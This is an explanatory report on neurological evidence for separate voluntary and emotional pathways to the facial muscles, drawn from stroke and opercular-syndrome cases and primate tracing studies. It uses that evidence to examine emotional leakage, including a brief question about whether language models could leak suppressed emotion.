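# Separate voluntary and emotional pathways to the face as an explanation of emotional leakage

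## How the face is moved, and what leakage means

People can move their faces on purpose, to pose for a photograph or show a dentist their teeth, but their faces also move involuntarily when they laugh, cry or are frightened. Neurologists have known since the nineteenth century that brain damage can remove one of these abilities and leave the other. Many writers on emotion have since used this fact to explain why a feeling someone is trying to hide sometimes shows on the face anyway, which psychologists call leakage.

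Töpper, Kosinski and Mull (1995), in *Volitional type of facial palsy associated with pontine ischaemia*, described a man of 57 whose left arm and leg had suddenly gone weak. The left corner of his mouth drooped when his doctors asked him to bare his teeth, but both sides moved evenly when he laughed. A scan two weeks later showed a stroke in the right upper part of the pons, the middle section of the brainstem.

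The muscles on the left and the nerve to them still worked, since the man used both when he laughed. The stroke had cut something higher up that he needed to move his face on request but not to laugh. If emotional movement bypasses the wiring for deliberate control, someone trying to keep a straight face may have no direct way to stop a smile at its source. Writers use this reasoning to get from patients like this one to leakage, but it is a long step, because the man was not hiding anything. His case shows that a laugh can move the mouth when a deliberate effort cannot, but not what happens when the two compete.

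### From cortex to muscle

Most muscles of expression run from bone to skin, so they pull on the skin and move no joint. Müri (2015), in *Cortical control of facial expression*, counts 17 pairs of them. One nerve on each side of the head, the facial nerve, drives the muscles on that side only. It passes through a canal in the temporal bone, emerges just in front of the ear and spreads into five main branches between the temple and the neck. (The chewing muscles have a different nerve.)

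The nerve fibres that move these muscles start in the left and right facial nuclei, which are clusters of cells in the brainstem. The facial nucleus is the largest motor nucleus in the human brainstem, and Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, links its size in apes and humans to their heavy use of the face in social life. Cells that drive the same muscle lie together in columns, so one part of the nucleus serves the mouth and another the area around the eyes. The signals for a polite smile, a sneer and a sob all pass through these cells.

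Neurologists divide the motor pathway to the face into two stages. Upper motor neurons carry signals from the brain's motor centres to the facial nucleus, and lower motor neurons carry them from there to the muscles. The best-known upper route, the corticobulbar tract, starts in the motor cortex and descends into the brainstem through the internal capsule, a dense band of fibres deep in each hemisphere. Some of its fibres end directly on the facial nucleus, while others end on nearby cells that pass the signal on. Töpper and colleagues concluded that their patient's stroke had interrupted this tract.

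Müri lists five areas of the cortex in each hemisphere that send signals to the face, in a map based largely on work on monkeys. Three of them mainly supply the lower face on the opposite side: the primary motor cortex, the ventral lateral premotor cortex just in front of it, and the caudal (rear) cingulate motor area on the hemisphere's inner surface. The other two, the supplementary motor area and the rostral (front) cingulate motor area, are also on the inner surface and supply the upper face on both sides. Structures beneath the cortex that take part in emotion, including the amygdala and the hypothalamus, also send signals, mostly through intermediate cells. Researchers agree that the facial nucleus has many inputs but dispute how far deliberate and emotional movements depend on separate ones.

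### Why a stroke usually spares the forehead

Damage to the facial nerve or its nucleus weakens that entire side of the face. A teaching recording from Ross University shows a patient with this lower motor neuron weakness on the right, who cannot raise the right eyebrow and whose right eye and right side of the mouth are also weak. Bell's palsy, a common disorder of the facial nerve, has the same pattern. A stroke above the nucleus typically makes the mouth droop on the side opposite the stroke, while the forehead still wrinkles on both sides.

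The traditional explanation is that the motor cortex of each hemisphere supplies the upper face on both sides but the lower face only on the opposite side. When a stroke disables one hemisphere, the other can still move both halves of the forehead. Müri favours a newer explanation based on blood supply. The usual stroke blocks the middle cerebral artery, which feeds the outer surface of the hemisphere. The areas most important for the upper face survive because they lie on the inner surface, which a different artery feeds.

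Central facial palsy spares the upper face less reliably than textbooks suggest. Wongwandee and Hongdusit (2025), in *Analysis of Upper Facial Weakness in Central Facial Palsy*, filmed 108 patients soon after a stroke and graded their faces for asymmetry. Of the 92 with facial weakness, 88 had it in the lower face and 70 had at least some in the upper face. Earlier studies had put the share with upper-face weakness anywhere from 7% to 54%. Wongwandee and Hongdusit counted asymmetry on any single upper-face measure as weakness, and they concede that such a sensitive test may have caught some ordinary asymmetry. The upper-face weakness was also generally milder than the lower, so "relative sparing" still describes most patients. The patients made all the graded movements on request, so how their foreheads moved during a laugh is unknown.

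Checking whether the forehead moves helps a doctor locate the damage, but it does not separate deliberate from emotional movement, because a damaged nerve weakens both. Matsumoto and Lee (1993), in *Consciousness, Volition, and the Neuropsychology of Facial Expressions of Emotion*, describe an unusual operation that makes the role of the facial nucleus clearer. Surgeons splice the nerve that supplies the shoulder onto a severed facial nerve. Patients can regain deliberate control of the face this way, but emotional expressions do not return on that side. Cells outside the facial nucleus now drive the muscles, and the signals that accompany emotion apparently do not reach those cells.

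### Posed and spontaneous movement

A posed facial movement is one that someone makes on request or on purpose. A spontaneous movement comes with an emotion, without a decision to make it. Doctors test the two separately at the bedside. Miele, Lavorgna and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional facial palsy*, advise doctors to ask the patient to raise the eyebrows, shut the eyes tightly, show the teeth and puff out the cheeks, and then to tell funny stories and watch the patient's face.

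These definitions of "posed" and "spontaneous" each combine whether the person decided to move with whether the person felt anything, but the two can vary independently. A shop assistant who smiles at the fortieth customer of the day probably hasn't decided to smile and may feel no pleasure. An actor who thinks about a real loss in order to cry on cue has decided to cry, and may well be grieving too. Zloteanu and Krumhuber (2021), in *Expression Authenticity*, give the more ordinary example of people who are really amused but deliberately laugh louder because others are present.

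Matsumoto and Lee concluded that simply dividing expressions into voluntary and involuntary could be misleading. Their main reason was display rules, which children learn and which govern what feelings to show, to whom and how strongly. By adulthood people follow many of these rules without thinking. They therefore proposed describing an expression along three scales: how far display rules have altered it, how well rehearsed the alteration is, and how much conscious effort it takes. A smile for the doctor scores high only on effort. The shop assistant's smile scores high on the first two scales and low on effort. A baby's cry scores low on all three.

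The shop assistant's smile is therefore neither posed nor spontaneous by the definitions above, and the loud laugh is partly both. The terms are still useful for patients, because the bedside test uses cases from the two extremes. But responding to "show me your teeth" and laughing at a story differ in whether the person decides to move, in the emotion involved, and slightly in the movement itself. If a patient can do one but not the other, the test can't show which of these differences mattered.

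### What counts as leakage

*Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, by the psychologists Ekman and Friesen (1969), distinguishes two ways deceivers can give themselves away. Leakage reveals what they are hiding, while a deception clue shows only that they are hiding something.

Their example is a person trying not to laugh while the joke goes on. They thought a blank face probably wouldn't be enough, and that the person would do better to set the jaw, bite the lip or press the lips together. If the corners of the mouth still quiver, that is leakage, which has three parts: an emotion (amusement), an attempt to hide it, and a visible trace of it. The quiver would be just a twitch if the person weren't amused, and an ordinary smile if they weren't trying to hide their amusement. If no trace showed, the concealment would have worked. If an onlooker notices only the bitten lip and can't tell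 whether it holds back laughter or tears, the bitten lip is a deception clue.

In this report, leakage means showing an emotion that a person or system is trying, or has been told, not to show. Ekman and Friesen used the word more widely, to cover hidden plans and past deeds as well as things people were concealing from themselves. The definition used here does not specify how the emotion gets through. Ekman and Friesen explained leakage partly by neuroanatomy, but their definition does not depend on that explanation either. Zloteanu and Krumhuber describe one school of thought that defines leakage as involuntary displays of felt emotion. Including "involuntary" in the definition makes a separate involuntary pathway seem partly established before anyone has looked at evidence from patients.

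An observer sees only one of the three parts of leakage, the trace. Showing that the person felt the emotion and tried to hide it takes separate evidence, usually the person's own report, a bodily measurement or the set-up of an experiment.

### Double dissociation

Töpper's patient had volitional facial paresis, in which posed movement is weak but spontaneous movement is intact. Patients with emotional facial paresis show the opposite pattern. Their posed movement is normal, but one side of the face lags when they smile at something funny. The first pattern alone would prove little, because baring the teeth on command might take a stronger signal than laughing does, and a single damaged route might carry only the weaker signal. But if that were the explanation, no patient should show the second pattern.

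Neuropsychologists call such a pair of findings a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs function A but spares B, and another does the reverse.

| Condition | Posed movement | Spontaneous movement |
|---|---|---|
| Volitional facial paresis | Weak | Normal |
| Emotional facial paresis | Normal | Weak |

The second row rules out the idea that one task is merely harder than the other. Each kind of movement must depend on something the other does not need. This does not establish how much the two share, but they share at least the facial nucleus, the nerve and the muscles. Müri describes isolated emotional paresis as far rarer than the volitional kind, and warns that a lesion often involves more than one important structure. Many patients fit neither row because they have both kinds of weakness. Töpper and colleagues noted that this is true of the overwhelming majority of patients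 whose damage to the descending motor tracts lies in the hemisphere.

This evidence has two competing interpretations. On the two-pathway view, posed and spontaneous movements reach the facial nucleus by largely separate routes. On the network view, the same interacting cortical areas produce both.

### Language models and the two questions

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text so far. Its internal activity during that computation consists of long lists of numbers, called vectors, and researchers can look for directions among them that correspond to a concept such as anger. Developers first train a base model to continue any kind of text. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to be an assistant with a characteristic manner, which may include how much emotion it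 expresses.

A model has no face, but a user can tell it to keep an emotion out of its writing, and a reader can look for traces. The definition of leakage can therefore apply to a model if something in the model counts as the emotion. Adolphs separates emotional states, which drive behaviour, from emotion concepts, such as the knowledge of what fear is and what causes it. He describes a woman who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She could explain fear perfectly well but handled snakes without showing any. He writes that she had the concept of fear, as a large language model would. Experiments are needed to find out whether models have anything beyond the concept.

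We still need to settle whether leakage requires two pathways or whether a single system doing two things at once could leak just as well. We also need to know whether language models contain anything comparable to the split neurologists have described in the face.

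## Patients who lose posed or spontaneous movement but keep the other

A German physician, Magnus, described a patient like Töpper's in an 1837 case report whose title translates roughly as "a case of the loss of the will's influence on some cranial nerves". By the 1880s, according to Müri, the neurologists Bechterew and Nothnagel were speculating about what anatomy could let a patient's face move in laughter but not on request. Later case reports tend to cite Monrad-Krohn's *On the dissociation of voluntary and emotional innervations in facial paresis* (1924), an early systematic statement of the problem published in *Brain*. It dealt with weakness "of central origin", meaning weakness caused by damage above the facial nucleus.

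Töpper and colleagues cite Monrad-Krohn as reporting that emotional movement is sometimes stronger than normal on the weak side of the face. Miele and colleagues propose that the centres for posed movement continuously suppress emotional movement, so a lesion that weakens those centres reduces the suppression. If they are right, the two kinds of movement can't be wholly independent, because damage to one changes the other. But the movement may only look stronger, because a mouth corner that droops at rest has to travel further to reach the same smile, and a doctor judging by eye could mistake the extra distance for a stronger pull. We can't tell which explanation is correct from a case report that only calls the movement "exaggerated".

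### Eleven patients and their lesions

Brain imaging later let neurologists match these signs to sites of damage in the brain. In a study that reviews still rely on, *Localization of emotional and volitional facial paresis*, Hopf, Hopf and Müller-Forell (1992) reported seven patients with emotional facial paresis and four with volitional facial paresis, and gave the site of the damage for each.

| Sign | Site of the damage | Patients |
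|---|---|---|
| Emotional facial paresis | Posterior thalamus | 2 |
| | Posterior thalamus and operculum | 1 |
| | Anterolateral thalamus and insula | 1 |
| | Mesial temporal lobe and insula | 1 |
| | Striatocapsular territory | 1 |
| | Frontal lobe white matter | 1 |
| Volitional facial paresis | Pyramidal tract within the hemisphere | 3 |
| | Motor cortex | 1 |

The thalamus is a large relay deep in each hemisphere. The striatocapsular territory includes the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia (cell groups that help to start and regulate movement), and the internal capsule beside it. The insula is cortex hidden in a deep fold on the side of the brain, and the operculum is the cortex that covers it. The mesial temporal lobe is the inner part of the temporal lobe and contains the amygdala. The pyramidal tract is the main bundle of fibres descending from the motor cortex, and the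 corticobulbar fibres for the face travel with it most of the way.

In all four volitional cases, the damage lies along a single path running down from the motor cortex. In the seven emotional cases, the damage is scattered from the frontal lobe to the inner temporal lobe. Four of these involve the thalamus, and none has damage listed in the motor cortex. Miele and colleagues attribute this scatter to connections between the thalamus and the frontal and temporal lobes.

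The difference in lesion location between the two groups is stronger evidence than eleven patients would usually provide. If doctors had misjudged some lopsided faces and the two labels were noise, we would not expect the lesions to fall in different parts of the brain. This argument assumes that the faces and the scans were judged independently, since someone who already knows which sign a patient has may look harder at one part of a scan.

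It is less clear which structure's damage caused the loss in any one patient. Three of the seven lesions that impaired emotional movement involved two structures, so damage to either could have been responsible. One of those three included the operculum, and damage to both opercula is the classic cause of losing posed movement. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the operculum covers parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, and the region that matters for posed movement is at the front. But they show that a region's name can be too broad to identify the part that matters. The two patients with damage to the posterior thalamus alone are easier to interpret.

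### Further cases of emotional paresis

Because emotional facial paresis is rare, neurologists rely heavily on single patients with small lesions. *Emotional facial palsy following striato-capsular infarction* (2008) describes a man of 32 whose main symptom after a small striatocapsular stroke was facial weakness when he smiled or laughed. The paper presents his case as strong evidence that the front arm of the internal capsule carries signals for emotional movement. In their review, Miele and colleagues describe an earlier patient whose striatocapsular stroke left the thalamus untouched. So emotional paresis does not require thalamic damage, even though the thalamus is the most common lesion site in the 1992 series.

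The review also reports that strokes on the inner surface of the hemisphere, in the supplementary motor area or the middle part of the cingulate cortex, can cause emotional paresis on the opposite side of the face. Damage deep in the frontal white matter, most often from a tumour, can have the same effect, as can tumours in the upper brainstem.

Some people with temporal lobe epilepsy have scarring of the inner temporal lobe, and Miele and colleagues report that these patients frequently show emotional paresis on the side of the face opposite the scar. Some researchers have proposed using this sign to work out which hemisphere the seizures come from. These patients sought treatment for seizures and were not selected for unusual smiles, so they are a useful check on the single cases. But many have had the scar for years, so their brains have had time to adapt and may not be a good guide to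 how a healthy brain is wired.

Counting Parkinson's disease as an example would add far more patients, but the disease impairs posed movement as well as spontaneous movement. It probably impairs spontaneous movement more, which is a weaker claim than the one the 1992 patients support. *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Facial Movements Reveals the Left Side of a Posed Smile* presents Parkinson's, which disrupts the basal ganglia, as an example of the same dissociation because patients show little genuine emotion on the face but can still produce expressions on purpose. However, *Investigating smiling asymmetries in Parkinson's disease through the whistle–smile reflex* describes facial muscles that move less and more slowly in general. It also recounts an earlier finding that, when patients posed expressions, the more expressive half of the face tended to match the less affected side of the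 body, which suggests that the disease affects posed movement too. Only about 5% of patients have a one-sided loss of expression, so most have no healthy half of the face to compare with the affected one.

### Strokes in the pons

The patients in the 1992 series had damage within the hemispheres. Töpper's patient, the man of 57 who could laugh evenly but not bare his teeth evenly, had damage much nearer to the facial nucleus. His stroke filled much of the front of the right upper pons, stopped at the midline, and spared the tegmentum, the rear part of the pons. A scan eight hours after he fell ill had not shown the stroke.

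A letter to the same journal in 1996 described almost a mirror image. A teacher, also 57, had become unsteady over three days, with slurred speech and trouble swallowing, and then developed weakness of the right arm, leg and face. The patient could neither whistle nor smile when asked, but smiled and laughed normally when something was funny. The forehead and eyes moved normally both times. MRI showed a single, sharply bounded stroke in the left half of the pons that again reached the front surface and spared the tegmentum.

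In both patients, then, posed smiles depended on signals passing through the front of the pons, while laughs did not. Wicht, Urban and colleagues (1998), in *Isolated voluntary facial paresis due to pontine ischemia*, narrowed the location further with a patient who had had a tiny stroke. They also used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which does not rely on judging a smile by eye. A magnetic pulse applied to the scalp excites the motor cortex, and electrodes record the response in the muscles. The test showed damage to the fibres for the face, while those for the tongue and limbs still worked. Wicht and colleagues concluded that the fibres for posed and emotional movement probably join below the middle of the pons. This leaves little distance in which they could join, because the facial nucleus is in the lower pons. However, the stimulation tested only the tract from the motor cortex,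 so the evidence that the emotional route was intact still came from observing the patient's face.

Strokes in the pons can also cause the opposite sign, emotional paresis. Miele and colleagues link it to strokes in the outer part of the tegmentum, which the strokes in 1995 and 1996 had spared. They also discuss one patient with a stroke low in the brainstem whose emotional weakness was on the same side as the stroke. Fibres for the lower face mostly cross the midline on their way down, so weakness on the same side suggests that the stroke damaged them after they had crossed. If so, the voluntary and emotional fibres stay separate even after crossing. This inference rests on one patient, and Miele and colleagues also state it conditionally.

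The pontine patients could also be explained without a separate emotional route, but two findings count against this. People generally laugh and cry with both sides of the face at once, so each hemisphere might send the signal for a laugh to both sides. If a stroke cut the fibres on one side of the pons, the fibres on the other side could then still move the whole face in a laugh, but not in a posed smile. Töpper and colleagues rejected this explanation because most patients with damage to the motor tracts in one hemisphere lose both kinds of movement on the opposite side. Müri, following earlier work, also points out that emotional facial paresis affects one side of the face, which suggests that each hemisphere controls emotional movement of the opposite half. If either hemisphere could produce a whole laugh, damage to one of them shouldn't make the laugh lopsided.

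The pontine strokes can't show how the cortex prepares the two movements, because fibres that run separately through the pons could still carry the output of one interconnected system above it.

### Foix-Chavany-Marie syndrome

In Foix-Chavany-Marie syndrome, damage to both opercula leaves people unable to move either side of the face, or the tongue, jaw and throat, on purpose. In *Atypical Presentations of Foix-Chavany-Marie Syndrome (FCMS) in Stroke*, Sanker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) write that patients cannot open their mouths, show their teeth, puff out their cheeks or speak, but can still yawn, laugh and cry. Magnus's patient of 1837 was probably the first on record, and the syndrome is named after three French doctors who described it in 1926. The usual cause is two strokes, often years apart, with the second damaging the side of the brain that had been compensating for the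 first.

*Foix-Chavany-Marie syndrome with an unusual presentation* (Ranke, Sachs and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that began unusually but followed a typical course. A 64-year-old woman had recovered well from a left-hemisphere stroke several years earlier. A new stroke in the right hemisphere left her unable to speak, weakened her left side and clamped her jaw shut so firmly that neither she nor her doctors could open it. Her jaw relaxed over the next three days, and the doctors could then examine her face. Both sides were weak when she tried to move them, but the weakness disappeared when she laughed, which the doctors showed in a published video. With therapy she regained single words and simple sentences, though her speech remained badly slurred and she still needed a feeding tube.

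Both hemispheres have lost control of posed facial movement in patients like her, so an intact pathway for posed movement from a healthy hemisphere can't explain why their faces move when they laugh. The remaining alternative is that some fibres in the damaged pathways survive and laughing activates them more strongly than deliberate effort does.

The syndrome is limited as evidence about emotion because the movements it spares are of different kinds. Xia, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Rare Case Report of Neuroimaging, Electrophysiological, and Dynamic Laryngoscopy Studies*, followed a man of 60 who for nearly a month could not keep his eyes closed on purpose for more than one to three seconds. He sometimes pushed his eyelids down with his fingers, but they opened again as soon as he let go. Yet he blinked normally and slept with his eyes fully shut. His case is one of the few in which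 the loss of deliberate control involves the upper face, but blinking and closing the eyes in sleep do not express emotion. When doctors write that "automatic" movement survives, they may mean a laugh, a yawn or a reflex, which do not necessarily use the same pathway.

The same man had pseudobulbar affect, a condition in which people laugh or cry in outbursts that may not match what they feel. The outburst often looks just like ordinary laughter. A laugh from such a patient therefore shows that the brain can still produce the movements of laughing, but it is poor evidence that amusement caused them. This matters for leakage, which requires a felt emotion to reach the face. Xia and colleagues also list a largely expressionless face among the typical signs of the syndrome. If a patient can laugh out loud but hardly shows the small expressions that accompany conversation, it is an overstatement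 to say that emotional expression is intact. Perhaps only the strong, stereotyped displays survive.

Ranke and colleagues put the number of published cases at nearly 200, a large number for this field, but some of the diagnoses are loose. Neither of Sanker and colleagues' two patients had damage to both opercula. One, a man of 66, had a stroke around the left operculum and another in the front arm of the right internal capsule. The other, aged 48, had strokes in the rear arm of the internal capsule on both sides. Sanker and colleagues reasonably conclude that damage to the fibres below the opercula can produce the same paralysis. However, they diagnosed the syndrome from the paralysis, and their case descriptions don't mention laughing, crying or yawning. The older man's laugh would have been especially informative, because Miele and colleagues place the fibres for spontaneous smiling in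 the part of the capsule that his stroke damaged. Another patient with the syndrome, who had also had a stroke in one side of the pons, lost emotional movements of the lower face as well. A doctor therefore has to check whether each patient has kept emotional movements, and can't infer it from the diagnosis.

Cases with damage on only one side are even rarer. In *Partial Anterior Opercular Syndrome as Surgical Complication*, Salomi, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) found fewer than 20 published cases, and in some of those a scan showed a second lesion elsewhere in the other hemisphere. Sanker and colleagues note that blood-flow scans have sometimes revealed a poorly working region on the side that looked healthy, and that it is still controversial whether a truly one-sided form exists.

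Recent reports cover only one or two patients each. *Foix-Chavany-Marie Syndrome Case Series*, a conference abstract, describes two patients, one of them a woman of 75 who had her second stroke in hospital after doctors stopped her blood thinner for kidney surgery. *Opercular syndrome (Foix–Chavany–Marie syndrome) secondary to corona radiata stroke and polymicrogyria* (Jaisukhalal, Noushad and colleagues, 2025) describes one patient who had both a stroke and a malformation of the cortex present since before birth. Seth, Eltahir and Gramizadeh-Naeini (2025), in *A Case of Foix-Chavany-Marie Syndrome with History of Glioblastoma*, describe one with a past brain tumour. These reports widen the list of causes but add little about how well emotional movement survives, which the doctors had less reason to measure than swallowing and speech.

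### Testing at the bedside

In the test Miele and colleagues describe, the doctor first asks the patient to keep an expressionless face and notes any difference between the two sides, because an existing droop will distort every later comparison. The requested movements and the funny stories come next. The test takes a few minutes and needs no equipment, but many doctors leave out the jokes, and the review's title calls emotional facial palsy a "rarely explored" sign. Wongwandee and Hongdusit graded only requested movements, so they would have missed any emotional paresis in their stroke patients.

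The bedside test is good enough to alert a doctor to a possible stroke or tumour, but it is much weaker as an experiment on how the brain divides control of the face.

One problem is that the posed and spontaneous movements being compared may differ in size. A slightly weak muscle can keep up with the healthy side in a small movement and fall behind in a large one. If a patient with the same mild weakness in both kinds of movement bares the teeth as hard as possible for the doctor and then chuckles faintly at a joke, the grimace will look lopsided and the chuckle even, and the doctor will record volitional paresis. A patient with an identical weakness who poses a small grin and then laughs hard will seem to have emotional paresis. Unmatched movements could therefore, in principle, produce both halves of the double dissociation from a single kind of damage. To rule this out, an examiner can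 ask for posed smiles of several sizes and compare each laugh with the posed smile in which the healthy corner of the mouth moved equally far.

The patient also has to find the joke funny. Patients are often polite to doctors, and a polite laugh is at least partly posed. In someone with emotional paresis it would look normal, and the doctor would miss the sign. In someone with volitional paresis it would look weak, and the doctor would conclude that both kinds of movement were lost. Either mistake would hide a real dissociation, so politeness may partly explain why there are so few published cases. It would help to let patients watch something they have chosen, preferably alone, and to ask them afterwards how funny it was. Pseudobulbar affect needs a separate check, because patients who have it may laugh involuntarily without being amused.

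Video is better than a photograph for showing these conditions. The reports from 1995 and 1996 illustrate each condition with a still picture, which shows a single moment that someone chose from a movement lasting a few seconds. It can't show whether one side of the face started late. Ranke's and Xia's teams both published video.

Whoever scores the film should not know where the lesion is or which clips show requested movements. Cutting the sound and mirror-reversing half the clips would partly hide this information, although an experienced viewer may still recognise a laugh from the eyes. Software that tracks points on the face avoids part of the problem, and *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Facial Movements* suggests using such measurements in clinics.

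Finally, the scorer needs to know how lopsided healthy faces are. According to a review of 49 experiments that Müri cites, the left half of the face plays a larger part in expressing emotion than the right. A right side that lags a little in a laugh may therefore be normal, and the scorer has to compare the patient's face with healthy people's faces or with old recordings of the patient before calling the lag emotional paresis.

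### How much weight the cases can bear

None of the reports above describes a test that met all of these conditions. It still seems clear that some patients have trouble mainly with posed movement and others mainly with spontaneous movement, because independent groups have described both patterns over many decades and the difference can be obvious on film. It is harder to say how common or how complete either pattern is.

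Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, and one report from 1929 is titled *Two Examples of Unusual Dissociation of Voluntary and Emotional Movements in Facial Paralysis*. A doctor who finds that a stroke has weakened both kinds of movement equally has little reason to write it up. This selection can make the dissociation look more common than it is, and it could also produce apparent dissociations where none exist. If thousands of doctors each compare one grimace with one laugh by eye, some will see a large difference by chance, in either direction, and those patients become case reports. But chance doesn't explain why the two kinds of loss go with lesions in different places, both in the 1992 series and within the pons, or why emotional weakness in epilepsy tends to appear opposite the scar. The location evidence is the best reason to take the dissociation at face value. A study that tested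 both kinds of movement in every stroke patient arriving at a hospital and reported all the results would strengthen that evidence.

The word "spared" should also be read with some caution, because it generally means that a doctor saw no difference between the two sides during a laugh. A side that had lost a tenth of its movement might well look normal. Müri interprets the brainstem cases as a sign that the two systems are independent all the way down to the facial nucleus, but that would require nearly complete sparing. If a laugh is only much better preserved than a posed smile, the two could share part of their route. The timing of the tests adds uncertainty because patients recover. After 18 days of treatment, Xia's patient could keep his eyes shut for more than a minute while lying down, but not yet while sitting up. A doctor who tests posed movement in the first week and happens to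 see a laugh in the third is comparing two different stages of recovery.

The evidence is also limited mostly to one side of the mouth. There is much less on the forehead and eyes, partly because strokes tend to spare them. Xia's patient is an exception, but the movements that patient kept were not emotional. The emotion involved is nearly always amusement, with some crying. People who try to hide a feeling are often hiding fear, anger or contempt, and none of the tests described here tried to provoke those, probably because frightening a patient is harder to justify than telling a joke.

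## The anatomical case for two pathways

A lesion shows only that something in the damaged area mattered, so anatomists have also tried to trace the fibres. Part of the proposed emotional route starts in the cortex, as the voluntary route does, so it is too simple to assign each kind of movement its own tract. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) give this simpler account in *Incorporating Consciousness into an Understanding of Emotion and Nonverbal Behavior*. They write that the pyramidal tract drives learned facial actions, while unconscious emotional expressions come from the extrapyramidal tract, a motor network that lies mainly beneath the cortex. To make the best case for two pathways, anatomists have to identify which cortical areas belong to each route and where their fibres go.

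### The voluntary route

The voluntary route starts in the primary motor cortex and the ventral lateral premotor cortex. Its fibres pass through the internal capsule and run down the front of the midbrain and pons alongside the fibres for the limbs.

The last stretch of the route to the facial nucleus is indirect. Kanbayashi and Sonoo (2021), in *The course of facial corticobulbar tract fibers in the dorsolateral medulla oblongata*, examined 33 patients with a stroke in the side of the medulla, the part of the brainstem below the pons. Eight had facial weakness of the upper motor neuron type on the same side as the stroke, even though the facial nucleus is in the pons. They concluded that fibres for the face run down past the nucleus into the medulla, cross the midline and climb back up. A stroke that damages them on the way up, after they have crossed, therefore weakens the face on the same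 side.

In monkeys, researchers can follow these fibres by injecting a tracer, which nerve cells take up and carry along their fibres, and later examining slices of the brain to see where it went. They can't do this in living people. *Facial paralysis*, a critical review of the textbook explanation, concluded that there was no direct anatomical evidence in humans that the cortex supplies the facial nucleus. People clearly have a working connection from the cortex to the facial muscles, because a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes those muscles respond, and strokes anywhere along the route can weaken posed movement. But neither finding shows whether the fibres end on the facial nucleus itself or on cells beside it. Müri cites comparisons between species suggesting that direct connections are more pronounced in humans and great apes than in other primates.

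The primary motor cortex also seems less important for the face than for the hand. In *The facial motor system*, Cattaneo and Pavesi (2014) describe a network of specialised areas behind voluntary facial movement, in which the primary motor cortex doesn't appear to be the "prime actor". Some of the surgical evidence in Müri's review fits this. One team found that removing the face area of the motor cortex in the non-dominant hemisphere did not paralyse the face. In a series of 11 patients, facial palsy followed removal of the left supplementary motor area but never the right. However, Müri warns that a slow-growing tumour can make the brain reorganise before surgery, so these patients may not show how a healthy brain works.

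### What tracing in monkeys adds

Most of what anatomists know about the cingulate motor areas comes from tracer studies in macaques by Robert Morecraft's group. Müri's map of five cortical face areas relies heavily on this work. Two of the five, the rostral and caudal cingulate motor areas, are the main reason for thinking that emotion has its own pathway from the cortex to the face.

Both receive strong input from limbic structures, the regions most closely tied to emotion. *The amygdalo-motor pathways and the control of facial expressions* (Gothard, 2014) describes a two-way loop between the amygdala and the rostral cingulate area. The cingulate area supplies the upper face and also sends fibres to brainstem centres that regulate the heart and other organs, so it could in principle wrinkle the brow and quicken the pulse together.

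The connection to the upper face matters because, as Adolphs writes, genuine emotions seem to engage the upper face more, while people have considerably more voluntary control over the lower face. The usual example is the muscle around the eye, which crinkles the skin at the corner in a smile of real enjoyment. Before the tracing work, this difference had no known anatomical basis. The rostral cingulate area supplies a plausible mechanism, since it receives heavy input from the amygdala and has a direct pathway to the upper face muscles.

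The anatomy does not support a division into an emotional upper face and a voluntary lower face. The primary motor cortex sends at least some fibres to every part of the facial nucleus, and most people can raise their eyebrows when asked. The supplementary motor area, which Müri counts among the areas essential for voluntary control, also supplies the upper face. The caudal cingulate area, which has strong limbic input, supplies the mouth. Its fibres end on cells that move the upper lip but not on those that move the lower lip.

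Müri uses the caudal cingulate area to explain how a patient who cannot move one side of the mouth on request can still move it when laughing. A typical stroke spares the inner surface of the hemisphere, so this area can still send signals to the opposite side of the mouth. Gothard describes the reverse case, in which surgeons removed part of the inner surface that included this area. Afterwards, the patients' spontaneous smiles were weaker but their voluntary smiles were not. The surgery also removed neighbouring tissue, so the result does not show that losing the caudal cingulate area alone caused the effect. Researchers also disagree about what the area does. *Investigating smiling asymmetries in Parkinson's disease through the whistle–smile reflex* assigns it voluntary movements with an emotional component, which places it somewhere between the two pathways.

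Morecraft, Binneboese and colleagues (2017), in *Localization of orofacial representation in the corona radiata*, followed the fibres from all five areas further down the macaque brain. The bundles ran separately just below the cortex. In the upper internal capsule they lay in a row, with the rostral cingulate fibres at the front and the primary motor fibres at the back, next to the caudal cingulate fibres. The bundles drew closer together as they descended, and all five overlapped in the lowest part of the midbrain.

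Some patients with strokes in the front of the pons have lost posed smiles but kept their laughs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cingulate fibres are the emotional pathway. The pons is below the midbrain, so if the human bundles mix as the macaque ones do, a stroke there should cut the cingulate fibres along with the motor ones and impair the laugh too. The signals for those patients' laughs probably reached the facial nucleus by another route.

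Strokes in the anterior limb of the internal capsule raise a similar problem. In macaques, the rostral cingulate fibres that run through this limb supply the upper face on both sides, but emotional facial paresis shows up as a lopsided smile. Miele and colleagues attribute the paresis to damaged connections between the thalamus and the frontal and temporal lobes, which do not run straight to the facial nucleus. The researchers also place the emotional fibres towards the back of the midbrain and pons, well away from the voluntary tract at the front. The "emotional pathway" may therefore be two pathways, one running directly from the cingulate cortex and the other passing through older structures in the core of the brainstem.

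### The emotional motor system

The second of these is close to what the Dutch anatomist Gert Holstege called the emotional motor system. He proposed that emotional behaviour has its own descending motor system, which produces a coordinated bodily response, including changes in the face, voice and internal organs.

Holstege and Subramanian (2016), in *Two different motor systems are needed to generate human speech*, treat the periaqueductal grey as central. This region of cells surrounds the fluid-filled channel in the midbrain and receives strong input from limbic regions and from the cingulate, insular and orbitofrontal cortex. It acts on the nucleus retroambiguus, a cell group in the medulla that connects directly to the motor neurons for the throat, voice box and breathing muscles. Damage to the periaqueductal grey makes cats, monkeys and people mute.

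On this account, speaking uses both systems at once. The emotional system produces the sound, and the motor cortex shapes it into words by moving the face, tongue and throat. Speech is therefore a useful example, in healthy people, of two descending systems contributing to one act without either blocking the other.

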